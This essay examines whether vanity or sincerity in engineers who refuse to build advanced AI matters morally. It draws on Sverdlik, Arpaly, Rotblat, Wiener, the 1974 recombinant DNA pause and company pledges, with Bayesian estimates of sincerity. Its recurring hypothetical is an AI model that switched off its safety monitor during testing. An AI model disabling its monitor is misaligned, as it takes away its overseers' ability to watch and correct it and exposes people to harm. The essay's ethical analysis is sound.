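Sverdlik would say that the motive can make this refusal wrong. Mill would disagree unless the motive changed what the engineer did. Scanlon could agree that the refusal is wrong but would look for a deeper explanation. According to Lillehammer, Scanlon traces the wrong of racial discrimination to the insult it expresses and to how widely people share the attitude, which shuts its victims out of important opportunities.

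A desire for admiration is much less likely than racism to make an act wrong. Ines's wish to be famous doesn't insult anyone in the way that a racist refusal insults the project leader. Pendergraft, in a review of *Motive and Rightness*, raises a related difficulty about another of Sverdlik's examples, in which wanting money makes an otherwise permissible act wrong. The motive and the act both seem neutral, so it is hard to see how combining them could produce a wrong. The same difficulty applies to wanting to be admired, which seems about as neutral as wanting to be paid.

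Sverdlik thinks a motive matters morally through its effects on how someone acts and how others respond, and this view also tends to favour Ines. If the repairs to the monitor prevented 100 units of harm, but Ines's hunger for attention led her to exaggerate in her letter and caused 15 units of needless panic, refusing was still right. If the repairs had prevented only 10 units, her refusal and letter together would have done more harm than good. Even then, she could have refused without exaggerating, so the letter is the natural thing to condemn.

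Sverdlik acknowledges an awkward consequence of his view, that a perfectly concealed motive makes no difference to whether an act is wrong. If Ines's vanity had affected neither what she did nor how anyone responded, he would have to judge her refusal exactly as he would a sincere one. If a journalist then published her diary months later, this might do harm by making the public cynical about other refusers. It would be strange if that could make her refusal wrong, though a consequentialist could reply that the risk of exposure was there from the start.

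Sverdlik also argues that an act can be wrong from one motive and permissible from another if the person is aware of both motives and could act on either. The danger bored Ines, so she had no better motive to act on. She could only refuse out of vanity or carry on with the work.

The philosopher Barbara Herman makes the most direct challenge to Scanlon, in a reply that Pomona College's course notes also describe. Her example is an emergency room doctor who follows the rule "treat the white patients first". On his shift, the most badly injured patients all happen to be white, so he treats everyone in the right order. Herman thinks his action is obviously wrong.

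Like the doctor, Ines followed a bad rule, which was to refuse any work that would make her famous for refusing it. The rule happened to lead her to the right choice, but under it she would have kept quiet if the public had favoured the training run. This is a good reason not to rely on her, just as a hospital should dismiss the doctor before his next shift. It is a much weaker reason to say she should have carried on with the training run, since nobody wishes the doctor had treated his patients in a different order.

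### When someone has two motives

Few people are as single-minded as Ines. Suppose four other engineers read the same test result, and each would lose pay and prospects worth 8 by refusing. They care to different degrees about the danger and about being admired:

| Engineer | Weight of the danger | Weight of admiration | Would refuse in secret? | Would refuse if there were no danger? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
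| Ada | 10 | 3 | yes | no |
| Ben | 3 | 10 | no | yes |
| Carla | 10 | 10 | yes | yes |
| Dev | 5 | 5 | no | no |

All four refuse because the two weights add up to more than 8 in each case. If refusing is right, all four do the right thing. Philosophers use the term "moral worth" for the further credit someone can earn by doing the right thing for good reasons, and they disagree about what earns it.

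Arpaly (2002), in *Moral Worth*, distinguishes this credit from the moral desirability of the act, and points out that even Kant never denied that his shopkeeper did the right thing. *From duty for the right reasons* (2018) quotes her later definition, which says that people are praiseworthy for doing the right thing if they do it for the reasons that make it right, and more praiseworthy the deeper their moral concern. On this view, all four engineers deserve some credit because the danger moved them all. Carla deserves as much as Ada despite her vanity, because she cares about the danger just as deeply.

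Markovits, in *Acting for the Right Reasons*, holds that an act has moral worth when the reasons that moved someone to do it coincide with the reasons that justify it. Admiration moved all four engineers but doesn't justify refusing, so on a strict reading none of their refusals would have moral worth. If the condition can be met by degrees, Ada comes closest, because the danger supplied 10 of her 13 units of motivation but only 10 of Carla's 20. Carla then ranks below Ada, although she cares as much about the danger and would also have refused in secret. That seems unfair to Carla, and Arpaly's emphasis on depth avoids the problem.

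In a sense, Ines did refuse because of the test result, since without it nobody would have wanted to interview her. The result both justified and motivated her refusal, but it motivated her only as a means to fame. To deny her refusal moral worth, Arpaly's and Markovits's accounts must therefore require that a person care about the danger for its own sake.

Sliwa (2016) instead holds that a morally worthy act comes from a concern to do what is right and the knowledge that the act is right. This condition doesn't obviously exclude a second motive, so Carla could meet it if her conscience really moved her. Ada might not meet it, because she may have been frightened for other people without ever thinking about right and wrong. Arpaly would still give her credit in that case, but Sliwa would not.

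The standard example of this disagreement is Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim escape from slavery while believing that he is doing wrong. People who think Huck deserves moral credit have a reason to prefer Arpaly's view. Requiring knowledge might also mean that very few people on either side of the dispute over building AI earn moral worth. Well-informed people disagree about whether anyone should refuse to build it, so an engineer could be right to refuse, and do so from conscience, without knowing that she is right.

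Ben's refusal could still deserve another sort of admiration. Rozeboom says in *The Motives for Moral Credit* that an extraordinarily difficult act can be praiseworthy even if its motive earns no moral credit. If Ben gave up a fortune, people might admire his nerve. Neither of Dev's motives would have been enough on its own. His vanity helped him do the right thing, and anyone the model might have hurt should be glad it did.

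### Why the motive doesn't refute the argument

The four premises of the precautionary argument for delay are about how dangerous the system is and what waiting would achieve, not about Ines. To reject the argument, a critic has to show that a premise is false or that the conclusion doesn't follow, and her diary doesn't show either of these.

Ines's vanity doesn't refute her argument. If it did, Ada could make the argument good by repeating the same four premises with a better motive, even though nothing about the model had changed. Rejecting the argument because of Ines's motive is an ad hominem fallacy, which means answering the person instead of what she says.

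A critic might say that he was only explaining why so many people find the argument attractive, and he may be right about their reasons. But those reasons don't make the argument wrong. People believe that smoking causes cancer for many reasons, including a dislike of the smell, and their belief is still true.

### When the motive does matter

Motives matter when listeners have to take someone's word for a premise. Suppose the company keeps the test result secret and only Ines will talk about it. Before she speaks, you think there is a 20% chance that the model really switched off its monitor. If she is honest, she would report it if it had happened, and would report it by mistake 5% of the time if it hadn't. Her story should then raise your estimate to about 83%. If she wants attention, she might tell the story half the time even if it were false, and your estimate should rise only to about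 33%.

If Ines would have told the story regardless of what happened, your estimate should stay at 20%. Her motive would make her testimony uninformative, but it wouldn't be evidence that the model was safe. Once the company publishes the test records, nobody needs her testimony.

Motives also help people predict what someone will do next. This is why Mill thought they mattered to our opinion of a person, especially when they reveal a lasting disposition. Suppose the public loses interest in AI and stops admiring people who refuse to build it. Ben and Dev go back to work, because their concern about the danger (3 and 5) is less than what they lose by refusing. Ada and Carla still refuse. A rival company that had agreed to pause for as long as these engineers stayed away would want to know which of them would keep refusing without public admiration.

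If the company instead repairs the monitor and this removes the danger, Ada and Dev return, while Ben and Carla keep refusing for as long as people applaud. Refusing for years is therefore not always a sign of sincere concern, since someone who refused because of the danger should be willing to return once it is gone.

Someone who hides a motive can also wrong people who rely on a false impression of it. Scanlon imagines telling a friend his troubles while the friend, who finds them ludicrous, is planning to use them in a comic novel. The friend would be wrong to let him go on. If campaigners tell Ines their plans and fears because they think she shares their aims, she wrongs them by not correcting them. She could put that right by telling them the truth, without going back to her old job.

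### The same test for people who build

People who build AI also have self-regarding motives, including salaries, shares and the prestige of working on an important technology. These motives don't refute the case for building. If an executive argues that her careful company makes the AI race safer, whether she is right depends on what her rivals would do without it. She could be right even if she wanted only to be rich. An executive who sincerely hopes to cure cancer may still be wrong to build, because a good motive doesn't make an argument sound.

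Her motives matter when outsiders have to trust her. If she says that private tests show the model is safe, and won't let anyone else run them, listeners should discount her word as they would Ines's. They should also ask whether the company would stay careful if it began losing customers as a result.

Money and status can affect what people honestly believe, so lying is only part of the problem. Kant described a tendency to argue against the strict demands of duty and make them "better suited to our wishes". An engineer whose shares will make her rich if the model launches on time may look harder for flaws in the case for delay than in the case for launching. Proving that she is sincere wouldn't remove this bias, so someone without shares would have to check her reasoning.

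Those who refuse can deceive themselves too. Ada gave up a good job, so it would be painful for her to learn that the model was harmless. If she then earns her living by lecturing about the danger, she also has a financial reason to keep believing in it.

Applying the same standard to both sides can still mean discounting some people more than others. An executive with shares worth $50 million usually has more to lose by changing her mind than an engineer who gives lectures. She may also control the tests that could prove her wrong, whereas Ada lost access to them when she resigned.

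## Judging the motives of individuals who refuse

Most people can't see an engineer's private reasons for refusing to build advanced AI, so they have to judge her motives from what she did. But someone might refuse out of conscience or to be admired. Her refusal is evidence of sincerity only if sincere people are more likely to refuse than people who want status.

Suppose 50 engineers at a company sincerely object to the next training run and another 50 care only about their status. If 60% of the sincere engineers and 20% of the status-seekers refuse to work on it, 30 of the 40 refusers are sincere. Someone who knows only that an engineer refused should therefore think there is a 75% chance that she is sincere. If newspapers then start to celebrate refusers, and the share of status-seekers who refuse rises to 50%, there are 25 status-seekers among the refusers, and the chance that a refuser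 is sincere falls to 30 in 55, or about 55%.

The answer also depends on what the observer thought beforehand:

| Chance that she is sincere, before she refuses | After a refusal with little publicity | After a refusal with a lot of publicity |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | 12% |
| 50% | 75% | 55% |
| 90% | 96% | 92% |

A cynic and an admirer can read about the same famous resignation, reason correctly, and still disagree almost completely about whether the engineer was sincere. But neither should think her less sincere than they did before. Publicity makes her resignation weaker evidence of sincerity, and the resignation would count against her only if status-seekers became more likely to refuse than sincere people.

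Staying is also weak evidence of an engineer's motives. When refusers get little publicity, 20 sincere engineers and 40 status-seekers stay, so a third of those who stay are sincere.

### Five tests

An observer who knows more about the refusal can do better than this. Five questions are useful because sincere people and status-seekers will tend to give different answers:

1. What did she give up?
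2. Would she have refused if nobody had been watching?
3. Does the refusal fit the rest of her conduct?
4. Does she keep refusing when people stop admiring it?
5. Did she arrange the refusal so that it would reduce the harm?

According to the theory of costly signals, a sacrifice is evidence of sincerity because an insincere person is less likely to make it, but an observer has to count only what the refuser lost. An engineer who resigns, for example, keeps the shares she already owns and loses only those she would have received later.

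Secrecy is the most direct test of motive, since a status-seeker gains nothing from a refusal that nobody sees. It is also the hardest to apply, because a completely secret refusal leaves no evidence. Observers usually have to look at what the person did before she had an audience, such as objecting to her manager or turning down a smaller project.

A person who really fears a technology will usually act on that fear in other parts of her life, even where few people notice. She might sell her shares in a similar company or take an obscure job that fits her principles. A status-seeker needs to be consistent only in public. Inconsistency is weaker evidence of status-seeking than it seems, though, because someone who has recently changed her mind will have a past that doesn't match her present views.

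The fourth question separates engineers like Ada, who would keep refusing after the public lost interest, from those like Ben, who would go back to work. The question can tell them apart only while the danger stays the same.

Finally, someone who cares about the harm will care whether her refusal reduces it. If she can either report a faulty monitor privately to a regulator or reveal it on television a month later, and the private report would clearly do more good, her choice is evidence of her motives. This test can be unfair to people who think the work is wrong in itself, because they may want only to stop doing it.

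Observers can combine evidence about a refuser's motives. Suppose the odds that an engineer is sincere after a well-publicised refusal are 30:25. Suppose also that sincere refusers are twice as likely as status-seeking ones to give up a large sum, and three times as likely to have objected in private first. If she did both, the odds rise to 180:25, a probability of about 88%. This assumes that the two facts are independent. If her family is rich, that could explain why she was willing both to lose the money and to risk annoying her manager, so the observer would be counting one fact twice.

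### Joseph Rotblat

Joseph Rotblat was a Polish physicist who joined the British team at Los Alamos, the American laboratory that designed the atomic bomb, in January 1944. He had agreed to work on the bomb only because he feared that Germany would build one. Late that year he learned that Germany had given up its effort to build a bomb, and he asked to leave. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. In *Retrospective*, an obituary for the journal Science, Holdren calls him the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds.

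Rotblat's colleagues didn't know why he left Los Alamos. The intelligence chief there had a thick file of allegations that Rotblat planned to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat showed that agents had invented many of the details. The chief conceded that the file was worthless, but insisted that Rotblat tell nobody why he was leaving. Rotblat and his friend James Chadwick, the head of the British team, agreed to say that Rotblat was worried about his wife, whom he had left in Poland. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists introduced his essay *Leaving the bomb project* (Rotblat, 1985) as the first time he had told the story.

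Rotblat kept quiet about his reasons for leaving the bomb project for four decades, which suggests he wasn't seeking admiration. But he didn't choose to be silent at first, so the early years reveal less about his character than the later ones. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Joseph Rotblat's Interview*, recorded in 1989, he explained that he had long been unwilling to discuss the matter and wrote his essay about it only after the Bulletin's editors pressed him. One of them, Holdren, agreed to do him a favour in return. Modesty may not have been his only reason for waiting. American agents had once suspected him of spying, so in the early Cold War he had good reason not to announce that he had left partly out of loyalty to the Soviets as wartime allies.

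Ruling out vanity doesn't prove that Rotblat acted from conscience, because people also leave jobs for private reasons. Suppose that 40% of the scientists on a secret project object to it on moral grounds, 40% want status and 20% have urgent family worries. If objectors and those with family worries each leave with probability 0.3, and status-seekers with probability 0.02, then about 64% of those who leave do so out of conscience, 32% leave for their families and only 4% are status-seekers. Rotblat said in the interview that the story about his wife was partly true. He had been separated from her since 1939, so the separation alone doesn't explain why he left when he did, but the Red Army's advance into Poland in 1944 may have given him new hope of finding her.

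The timing fits his stated reason better. Rotblat recalled that in March 1944 General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, said over dinner that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. This shocked Rotblat, but he stayed for several more months. He told an interviewer for the National Security Archive that he couldn't be sure the Germans wouldn't find a shortcut. So he left when his reason for being there had gone, rather than when he was most upset.

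Rotblat's later career is also good evidence that he was sincere. He moved into medical physics because he wanted to decide for himself how people would use his work, and he spent the rest of his academic life at a medical college and hospital. He also campaigned against nuclear weapons and helped to found the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from rival countries discussed disarmament. Someone very cynical could say he campaigned for prestige, since the campaign eventually won him a share of the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize, but it is harder to say that about his decades of hospital physics.

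Rotblat's departure did not slow work on the bomb, and he had no way to make it do so. That would count against him if he had claimed to be leaving to stop the project. But he claimed that his own work no longer had a purpose that justified it, and leaving was enough to act on that.

Almost all of this comes from Rotblat himself, more than forty years after the event. In the essay, Groves calls subduing the Soviets the real purpose of the bomb, while in the interview he calls it only one purpose. It is also uncertain whether Rotblat was the only scientist to leave for moral reasons, because an order like the one he received could have hidden other cases.

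### Norbert Wiener

During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener worked at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on how to aim anti-aircraft guns. In late 1946, a researcher at an aircraft company asked him for a copy of a wartime report. Wiener refused and published his answer in The Atlantic Monthly in January 1947, under the title "A Scientist Rebels". He added that he did not expect to publish any future work that irresponsible militarists could use to do damage.

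Refusing required almost no sacrifice from Wiener, an established professor turning down a stranger's request. He admitted that the man could get the report elsewhere with enough effort, and that his refusal was therefore only a formal protest. He was glad of the chance to raise the moral issue, and wanted other scientists to see the letter so they could decide for themselves.

Wiener turned his private letter of refusal into a magazine article, but that doesn't help much in judging whether he was sincere or vain. Colleagues remembered him as a man who needed constant reassurance about his standing, so he may have been showing off. But a private refusal would have achieved nothing, since the company could get the report anyway. The letter could do good only by influencing its readers, so one would expect a sincere man in his position to publish it, as well as a vain one.

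His actions at other times are more useful for judging his motives. In October 1945, more than a year before the article, he wrote to a colleague that the atomic bomb had given him an attack of conscience about his war work. In early 1947 he withdrew from a computing conference at Harvard because the US Navy was a sponsor. Two years later he wrote privately to Walter Reuther, the leader of the American car workers' union, to warn that automatic factories could put his members out of work.

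Public opinion also became less favourable to Wiener's position. In 1947 he was far from alone, as many well-known physicists were expressing regret about the bomb. After the Korean War began in 1950, a scientist who wouldn't help the armed forces was more likely to attract suspicion than praise, and the military was paying for much of the American research in fields close to Wiener's. He went on refusing military work until he died in 1964, even though doing so brought him less admiration and greater disadvantages than before, which is strong evidence that he meant it.

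Norbert Wiener's record wasn't perfectly consistent. In 1948 he published *Cybernetics*, his book on control and communication in machines and animals, while acknowledging that people might use its ideas for harm. Some of his collaborators at MIT also had military funding. These facts raise doubts about how strictly he applied his rule, but they hardly suggest that he adopted it for applause, though he may well have been vain as well as sincere.

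### Jacob Coxon

Jacob Coxon's case is much more recent, so observers have less evidence to judge it by. He resigned in September 2026, aged 27, after three years working on pretraining at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He said he was leaving the industry.

Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that he left Anthropic after four months, although employees had to stay for six before they owned any of their shares outright. He doesn't say what his shares were worth, but they were probably valuable, since Anthropic was hoping for a $2 trillion valuation. Someone who was merely tired of the job would have had a strong reason to wait two more months, until November. His early departure suggests that he either felt some urgency or valued something else, perhaps conscience or fame, more than the money.

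Other researchers who resigned over safety had worked for years, and Mills presumes that their stock had already vested. Ranking them below Coxon for that reason alone would be a mistake, because resigning couldn't make them give up shares they already owned, and they may have lost more future income than he did.

Coxon also kept his shares in OpenAI. If they are worth a lot, he could more easily afford to lose his Anthropic shares. He told Mills that he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation", but his OpenAI shares still gave him a reason to want AI companies to prosper. He spoke against that interest when he accused both companies of acting irresponsibly, because he could lose money if the public took his warning seriously and OpenAI's value fell.

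Coxon's announcement on the social network X had more than 115 million views within about a day, and Mint later put the figure above 125 million. Those numbers are evidence about his motive only to the extent that he expected such attention when he decided to resign. Suppose a status-seeker refuses with probability 0.2 when there is no chance of fame and 0.5 when fame is certain, with the probability rising in proportion to the chance of fame. If Coxon thought he had a one-in-ten chance of becoming famous, the status-seeker's probability is 0.23, and an observer who began at 50% should put the chance that he was sincere at about 72%. If he knew that the post would be a sensation, the observer should put it at 55%. His interviews are weaker evidence of sincerity than a resignation made with little expectation of fame, because by then he knew that he had an audience.

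In one of those interviews, he told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but was worried about what the pressure would do in future. He also called the word "doom" kind of silly. A man who wanted only attention would have had little reason to volunteer remarks that made his story less dramatic. A critic could reply that the remark about Anthropic fits badly with his earlier claim that neither company was acting responsibly. The two statements are compatible if the race itself is what is irresponsible. This is close to how Stanciuc explains his argument, which is that the safety work is real but inadequate to the pressure on the companies.

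Coxon's past work is ambiguous evidence of his motives. He had spent three years helping to build the kind of models he now warns about, but he may have changed his mind as the models improved. He may already have been worried when he moved to Anthropic, which had a reputation for being more cautious, or he may just have wanted a better job. It would help to know whether he objected inside either company before he resigned.

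According to Mint, he also used his post to call for AI companies to coordinate, suggest that they might need to pause capability improvements for a while, and urge other researchers to think about what they were about to build. He needed publicity to do this, since a quiet resignation after four months would have reached almost nobody. As with Wiener, the publicity therefore doesn't show whether he also enjoyed it.

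It is too early to know whether he will keep refusing once people lose interest. If he joins another AI company after the attention fades, with the danger unchanged, that will be evidence against his sincerity. Staying away for ten years, even as people forget his name, will be better evidence for it than anything he said in September.

### Signing a statement and staying in the job

In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter published two months before Coxon resigned, employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government to help develop the means to slow automated AI research. The letter had 1,386 signatories at one count, including Anthropic's chief executive, OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Google DeepMind, all still in their posts.

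Signing carried very little risk. An Anthropic engineer who signed was agreeing with her own chief executive, so she had no reason to fear for her job and might even have felt some pressure to sign. If 90% of worried employees and 70% of unworried ones would sign such a statement, a signature raises the chance that someone is worried from 50% to only 56%. Coxon gave up a job and shares when he resigned, so by the same reasoning his resignation is much better evidence of worry.

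But the signatories say that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to slow down together. Someone who believes this can sincerely fear the technology and still see little point in resigning. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that going slower would give people much-needed time but that no one was willing to stop alone. Ilya Sutskever, who runs the company Safe Superintelligence, thought the plan would work only if it was international and could make things worse if done badly.

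John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed the statement to help establish common knowledge that coordination might be needed. Common knowledge means that everybody knows something and knows that the others know it too. Establishing it takes many names, and the organisers would not have got 1,386 if each signatory had had to resign first. The statement was possible because signing required little sacrifice, which also makes one signature poor evidence of a person's motives.

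The signatories' reasoning is also convenient, since it allows them to keep their salaries. That doesn't make it wrong, but an observer might look for signs that they would act on it even against their own interests. Schulman said he would like AI companies to start designing the coordination mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved. Several signatories have the authority to order that work, and whether they do so will be better evidence of their motives than their signatures are.

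Employees who stay can also take risks by speaking out. Evan Hubinger, the head of alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon. Stanciuc reported that Hubinger also put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10% and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Few employees would say this about their own company's main safety problem. Hubinger took less risk than he would have elsewhere, because Anthropic has built its reputation partly on being frank about danger, but his remark is still better evidence of concern than a signature next to his employer's.

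### How observers misjudge refusers

Even an observer who knows all the facts may judge a refuser unfairly, especially if the refusal seems to reflect badly on the observer. Psychologists use the term "do-gooder derogation" for the tendency to put down people who act on moral grounds. Minson and Monin (2011) studied it in *Do-Gooder Derogation* by asking meat-eaters about vegetarians.

In their first study, 47 students who ate meat wrote down three words that came to mind when they thought of vegetarians. Nearly half of them (47%) gave at least one negative word, such as "preachy" or "self-righteous". The students also rated how moral vegetarians and meat-eaters were, on a seven-point scale, and guessed how vegetarians would rate the two groups. They saw vegetarians as slightly more moral than meat-eaters, by 0.32 points, but expected vegetarians to see a gap of 2.89 points. The wider the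 gap a student expected, the more negative their words tended to be (a correlation of −0.52).

A correlation can't show that the expected criticism caused the hostility, so Minson and Monin ran an experiment with 255 other students. Half thought about how vegetarians would judge their morality before rating vegetarians, and the other half rated them first. Those who had thought about being judged were harsher, averaging 3.79 against 3.62 on a seven-point scale where higher numbers are worse. The effect is small, but the researchers had told the students nothing new about vegetarians.

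The students' fears were also exaggerated. In a follow-up survey of 67 people, meat-eaters expected vegetarians to rate their morality at −1.14 on a scale from −3 to 3. The vegetarians actually gave them −0.33, which is still slightly negative.

An earlier experiment that Minson and Monin describe is closer to refusing work. Monin and two colleagues (2008) asked some participants to pick the culprit from a set of burglary suspects in which the evidence pointed to the only black man. Participants who only watched preferred someone who called the task offensive and refused it over someone who went along with it. Those who had already accused the black suspect disliked the refuser, but less so if they first had a chance to affirm their own worth.

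Engineers who stay at an AI company after a colleague resigns are in a similar position to the participants who had made the accusation. They may be quick to call her self-righteous because they see her decision as a criticism of theirs. But they are also the people most likely to know whether she objected in private, so an outsider should take seriously the facts they report and discount their opinion of her character. None of these studies involved anyone giving up a job, though, and Minson and Monin describe the attitude to do-gooders as ambivalence rather than plain hostility.

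People make a different mistake when they judge someone who benefits from doing good. In *Tainted Altruism*, Newman and Cain (2014) told participants about a man who volunteered at a woman's workplace solely to win her affection. Some read that she worked at a homeless shelter, and others that she worked at a coffee shop. Participants thought worse of him when his plan also helped the homeless, rating his morality 4.75 out of 9 in the shelter version and 5.62 in the coffee shop version. A third group read both versions and rated him about equally moral in each (5.11 and 5.33), which suggests that people don't endorse the harsher judgement once they see the comparison.

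In another experiment, 93 people imagined hiring a fundraiser who raised more money for them than a rival but took a larger fee. Those raising money for a charity gave up about $173,000 on average before they would hire him, compared with about $59,000 for those raising money for a corporation. Disapproval of his profit would therefore have left the charity with less money.

Newman and Cain think people compare a self-interested helper with someone who helps without personal gain, but don't compare a purely selfish person with anyone better. To test this, they described a businessman who wanted more customers. People rated him 5.70 if he gave millions to charity to attract them and 6.34 if he spent the money on advertising. When the researchers reminded people that he could have done the other thing instead, the ratings were 6.53 for the donation and 5.49 for the advertising.

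A critic who learns that a refuser enjoyed being famous may compare her with an imaginary person who refused in secret for purely moral reasons. The critic should also compare her with a colleague who wanted recognition just as much and sought it by finishing the model. People in these experiments knew for certain that the motive was selfish, but critics of a real refuser usually have to guess her motive, so they can get it wrong as well as choose the wrong comparison.

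In *Social Rewards Protection Theory*, Hafenbrädl (2026) argues that these judgements are harsh because people reserve praise, trust and status for those who make a real sacrifice, and treat anyone who claims these rewards without making one as a cheat. He repeated the volunteering experiment with 798 participants and again found a penalty for helping at the shelter (4.63 against 5.33). But when the man admitted to the woman beforehand that he was there only because he wanted to date her, the penalty disappeared (5.07 against 5.09). In a further experiment, participants rated people who did good to win praise, liking, trust or status as less moral than people who had merely bought a novel or gone for a hike.

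If he is right, a refuser could protect herself by disclosing what she gains. An engineer with a book contract might do better to mention it in her resignation letter than to let a journalist find it. The theory also helps explain why people find Rotblat easier to admire than Wiener or Coxon. Hafenbrädl found that a resort owner who cleaned a beach to attract tourists scored 6.98 if he kept quiet about it and 6.53 if he advertised it. Advertising did not make the beach any cleaner, but telling people about the danger may often be most of the good a refusal can do. In those cases, an audience that rewards silence will prefer the less useful refusal.

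### Knowing one's own motives

If Kant was right, even the refuser may not fully know why she refused. He thought that even the most strenuous self-examination could never entirely uncover the secret motives behind an act that seemed to come from duty.

Daniel Batson and colleagues found some support for this in experiments published in 1997. Participants had to divide two tasks, one clearly better than the other, between themselves and another person. The researchers suggested that tossing a coin would be fair and supplied one. About half the participants tossed it, in private, and roughly nine in ten of those still got the better task, compared with the half expected from a fair coin. Some may have cheated, but others probably found a reason to toss again, or decided after the toss which side meant they got the better task. Those who tossed the coin also tended to think that they had acted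 more morally than those who did not.

An engineer who asks herself whether she would have refused in secret can deceive herself in a similar way, because she is predicting what she would have done in a situation that never arose, and she wants the answer to be yes. Rotblat was unusually frank about this kind of uncertainty, writing after forty years of campaigning that he could not guarantee he would behave any differently if a similar war came again.

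Before she resigns, she could learn more about her motives by asking a colleague to publish the worrying test result without naming her. If she finds herself inventing reasons why it has to come from her, vanity may be part of the explanation. But some of those reasons could be good. Journalists may ignore an anonymous warning, and readers can't tell what its author gave up, so she might be right to sign it even though she knows she will enjoy the attention.

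## Judging the motives of companies and professions that pause

The people who run a company may all vote for a pause for different reasons. Suppose a company has five directors. Two fear that the next model could cause a catastrophe, two fear lawsuits, and one wants good publicity before a share sale. All five vote to delay the model. If a delay needs three votes, the company would have delayed even if no director had feared a catastrophe, but if it needs four, the company would have gone ahead with the model. The directors' motives are the same in both cases, but their fear of a catastrophe changes the company's decision only when a delay needs four votes.

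The philosopher Peter French argued in *The Corporation as a Moral Person* (1979) that a corporation can have its own intentions, because its rules about who decides, and on what grounds, combine many people's choices into one decision. One can use this idea without believing that companies have minds. Asking about a company's motive means asking what would have changed its decision, which depends on who has the power to decide, what they stand to gain or lose, and which promises bind them.

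At Anthropic the founders have most of that power. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) studied the document that the company filed before selling shares to the public. He concluded that the founders will largely run Anthropic indefinitely through a special class of share. With the employees' support, they can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is supposed to hold the company to its mission. The founders' beliefs, though they can change, are therefore a better guide to what Anthropic will do than a chief executive's beliefs are at a company whose shareholders can dismiss him.

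### Sunk costs and tied hands

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), by the political scientist James Fearon, describes two ways a government can convince others that it will defend an ally. It can sink costs, for example by moving troops to the border, which is equally expensive whether or not it fights. Or it can tie its hands, for example by promising its voters that it will fight, which does it little harm unless it backs down. In Fearon's model, leaders did better on average by tying their hands, although this also made war more likely.

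Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied this distinction to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They added two kinds of cost, those that a developer pays in instalments, such as regular outside inspections, and those that it can later recover, such as research that eventually improves its products. One example they praised was Anthropic's decision to hold back its chatbot Claude until another company had released a similar one. Toner was then on the board of OpenAI, a rival of Anthropic.

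The distinction matters once a pause becomes inconvenient. Suppose a company halts training for six weeks and loses 10 units. It then finds that it could gain 30 by resuming before the safety work is finished. The 10 units are gone whatever it does, so it resumes. If it had also deposited 40 with an independent body, to be forfeited if it resumed early, resuming would leave it 10 worse off and it would wait. Sunk costs show what a company was willing to lose at the time, but outsiders have a reason to expect the pause to continue if the company has tied its hands. The penalty has to be large enough, however. If breaking the promise brought only a week of bad press, equivalent to losing 5, the company would still gain 25 by resuming.

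### The pause on recombinant DNA

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, DNA joined from different sources. One kind could give bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to make toxins, that they did not naturally have. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause tumours, to DNA that could multiply in bacteria. Berg and his colleagues did not ask for a pause in other recombinant DNA research, but they advised caution about putting animal genes into bacteria.

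The pause ended with the conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975. The roughly 150 attendees agreed that most of the experiments could go ahead in laboratories whose precautions matched the risk, but they continued to rule out a few of the most dangerous ones. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biology, issued detailed guidelines in June 1976.

Critics thought the biologists were regulating themselves so that nobody else would. Senator Edward Kennedy complained in 1975 that scientists alone had imposed and lifted the pause, so they were making public policy in private. The organisers had also kept biological weapons and the genetic alteration of people off the agenda, which left mainly the questions biologists could claim to answer best.

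This charge is more plausible for 1975 than for 1974. When Berg's group wrote its letter, few people outside biology knew about the experiments, and no legislature was about to restrict them. Scientists who only wanted to avoid regulation could have kept quiet. Berg's group instead published a warning in a leading journal and asked the NIH to consider writing guidelines.

The publicity they generated then changed the scientists' incentives. By the time they met at Asilomar, they knew that politicians might write the rules if they failed to agree on any, and lawyers at the meeting told them that they could be liable if someone got hurt. When Congress considered bills to regulate the research in 1977, many biologists lobbied against them, and none passed. The scientists could still have been sincerely worried about the hazard in 1974, even if they had come to worry about Congress by 1977.

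The biologists had no inspectors, but the pause was partly self-enforcing because scientists earn credit by publishing their results. Anyone who broke the pause would have had to reveal the violation to benefit from it. No violation came to light. An AI company, by contrast, can train a model in secret and still profit from selling it.

The biologists also had little to gain commercially by stopping. Genentech, the best known of the early companies built on the technique, dates from 1976. Stanford University applied for a patent on the basic method in November 1974, in the middle of the pause, and the method's inventors, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, had both signed Berg's letter. But the patent would have been worth just as much without a pause.

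In 1977, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, who were racing to clone the gene for rat insulin, used a plasmid (a ring of DNA that carries genes into bacteria) before the NIH had certified it. They destroyed the clones and started again with an approved plasmid. The episode suggests that a profession's good intentions may not last when its members are racing for a valuable product. It is poor evidence about why Berg stopped in 1974, since different people broke a different rule.

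### The pledge that Anthropic rewrote

Anthropic adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, promising to pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up with them. The company was limiting its own future choices, because the promise cost almost nothing while its models were weak but could become very expensive later.

In February 2026 Anthropic published a new version. According to an unsigned summary on the website Mentat, the company replaced the automatic promise with a pause that applies only if it judges that it is leading the race and that the risk is "material". It kept its safeguards against biological and chemical weapons, its safety officer and its board's oversight. Mentat points out that Anthropic made the change amid record fundraising rather than in a crisis.

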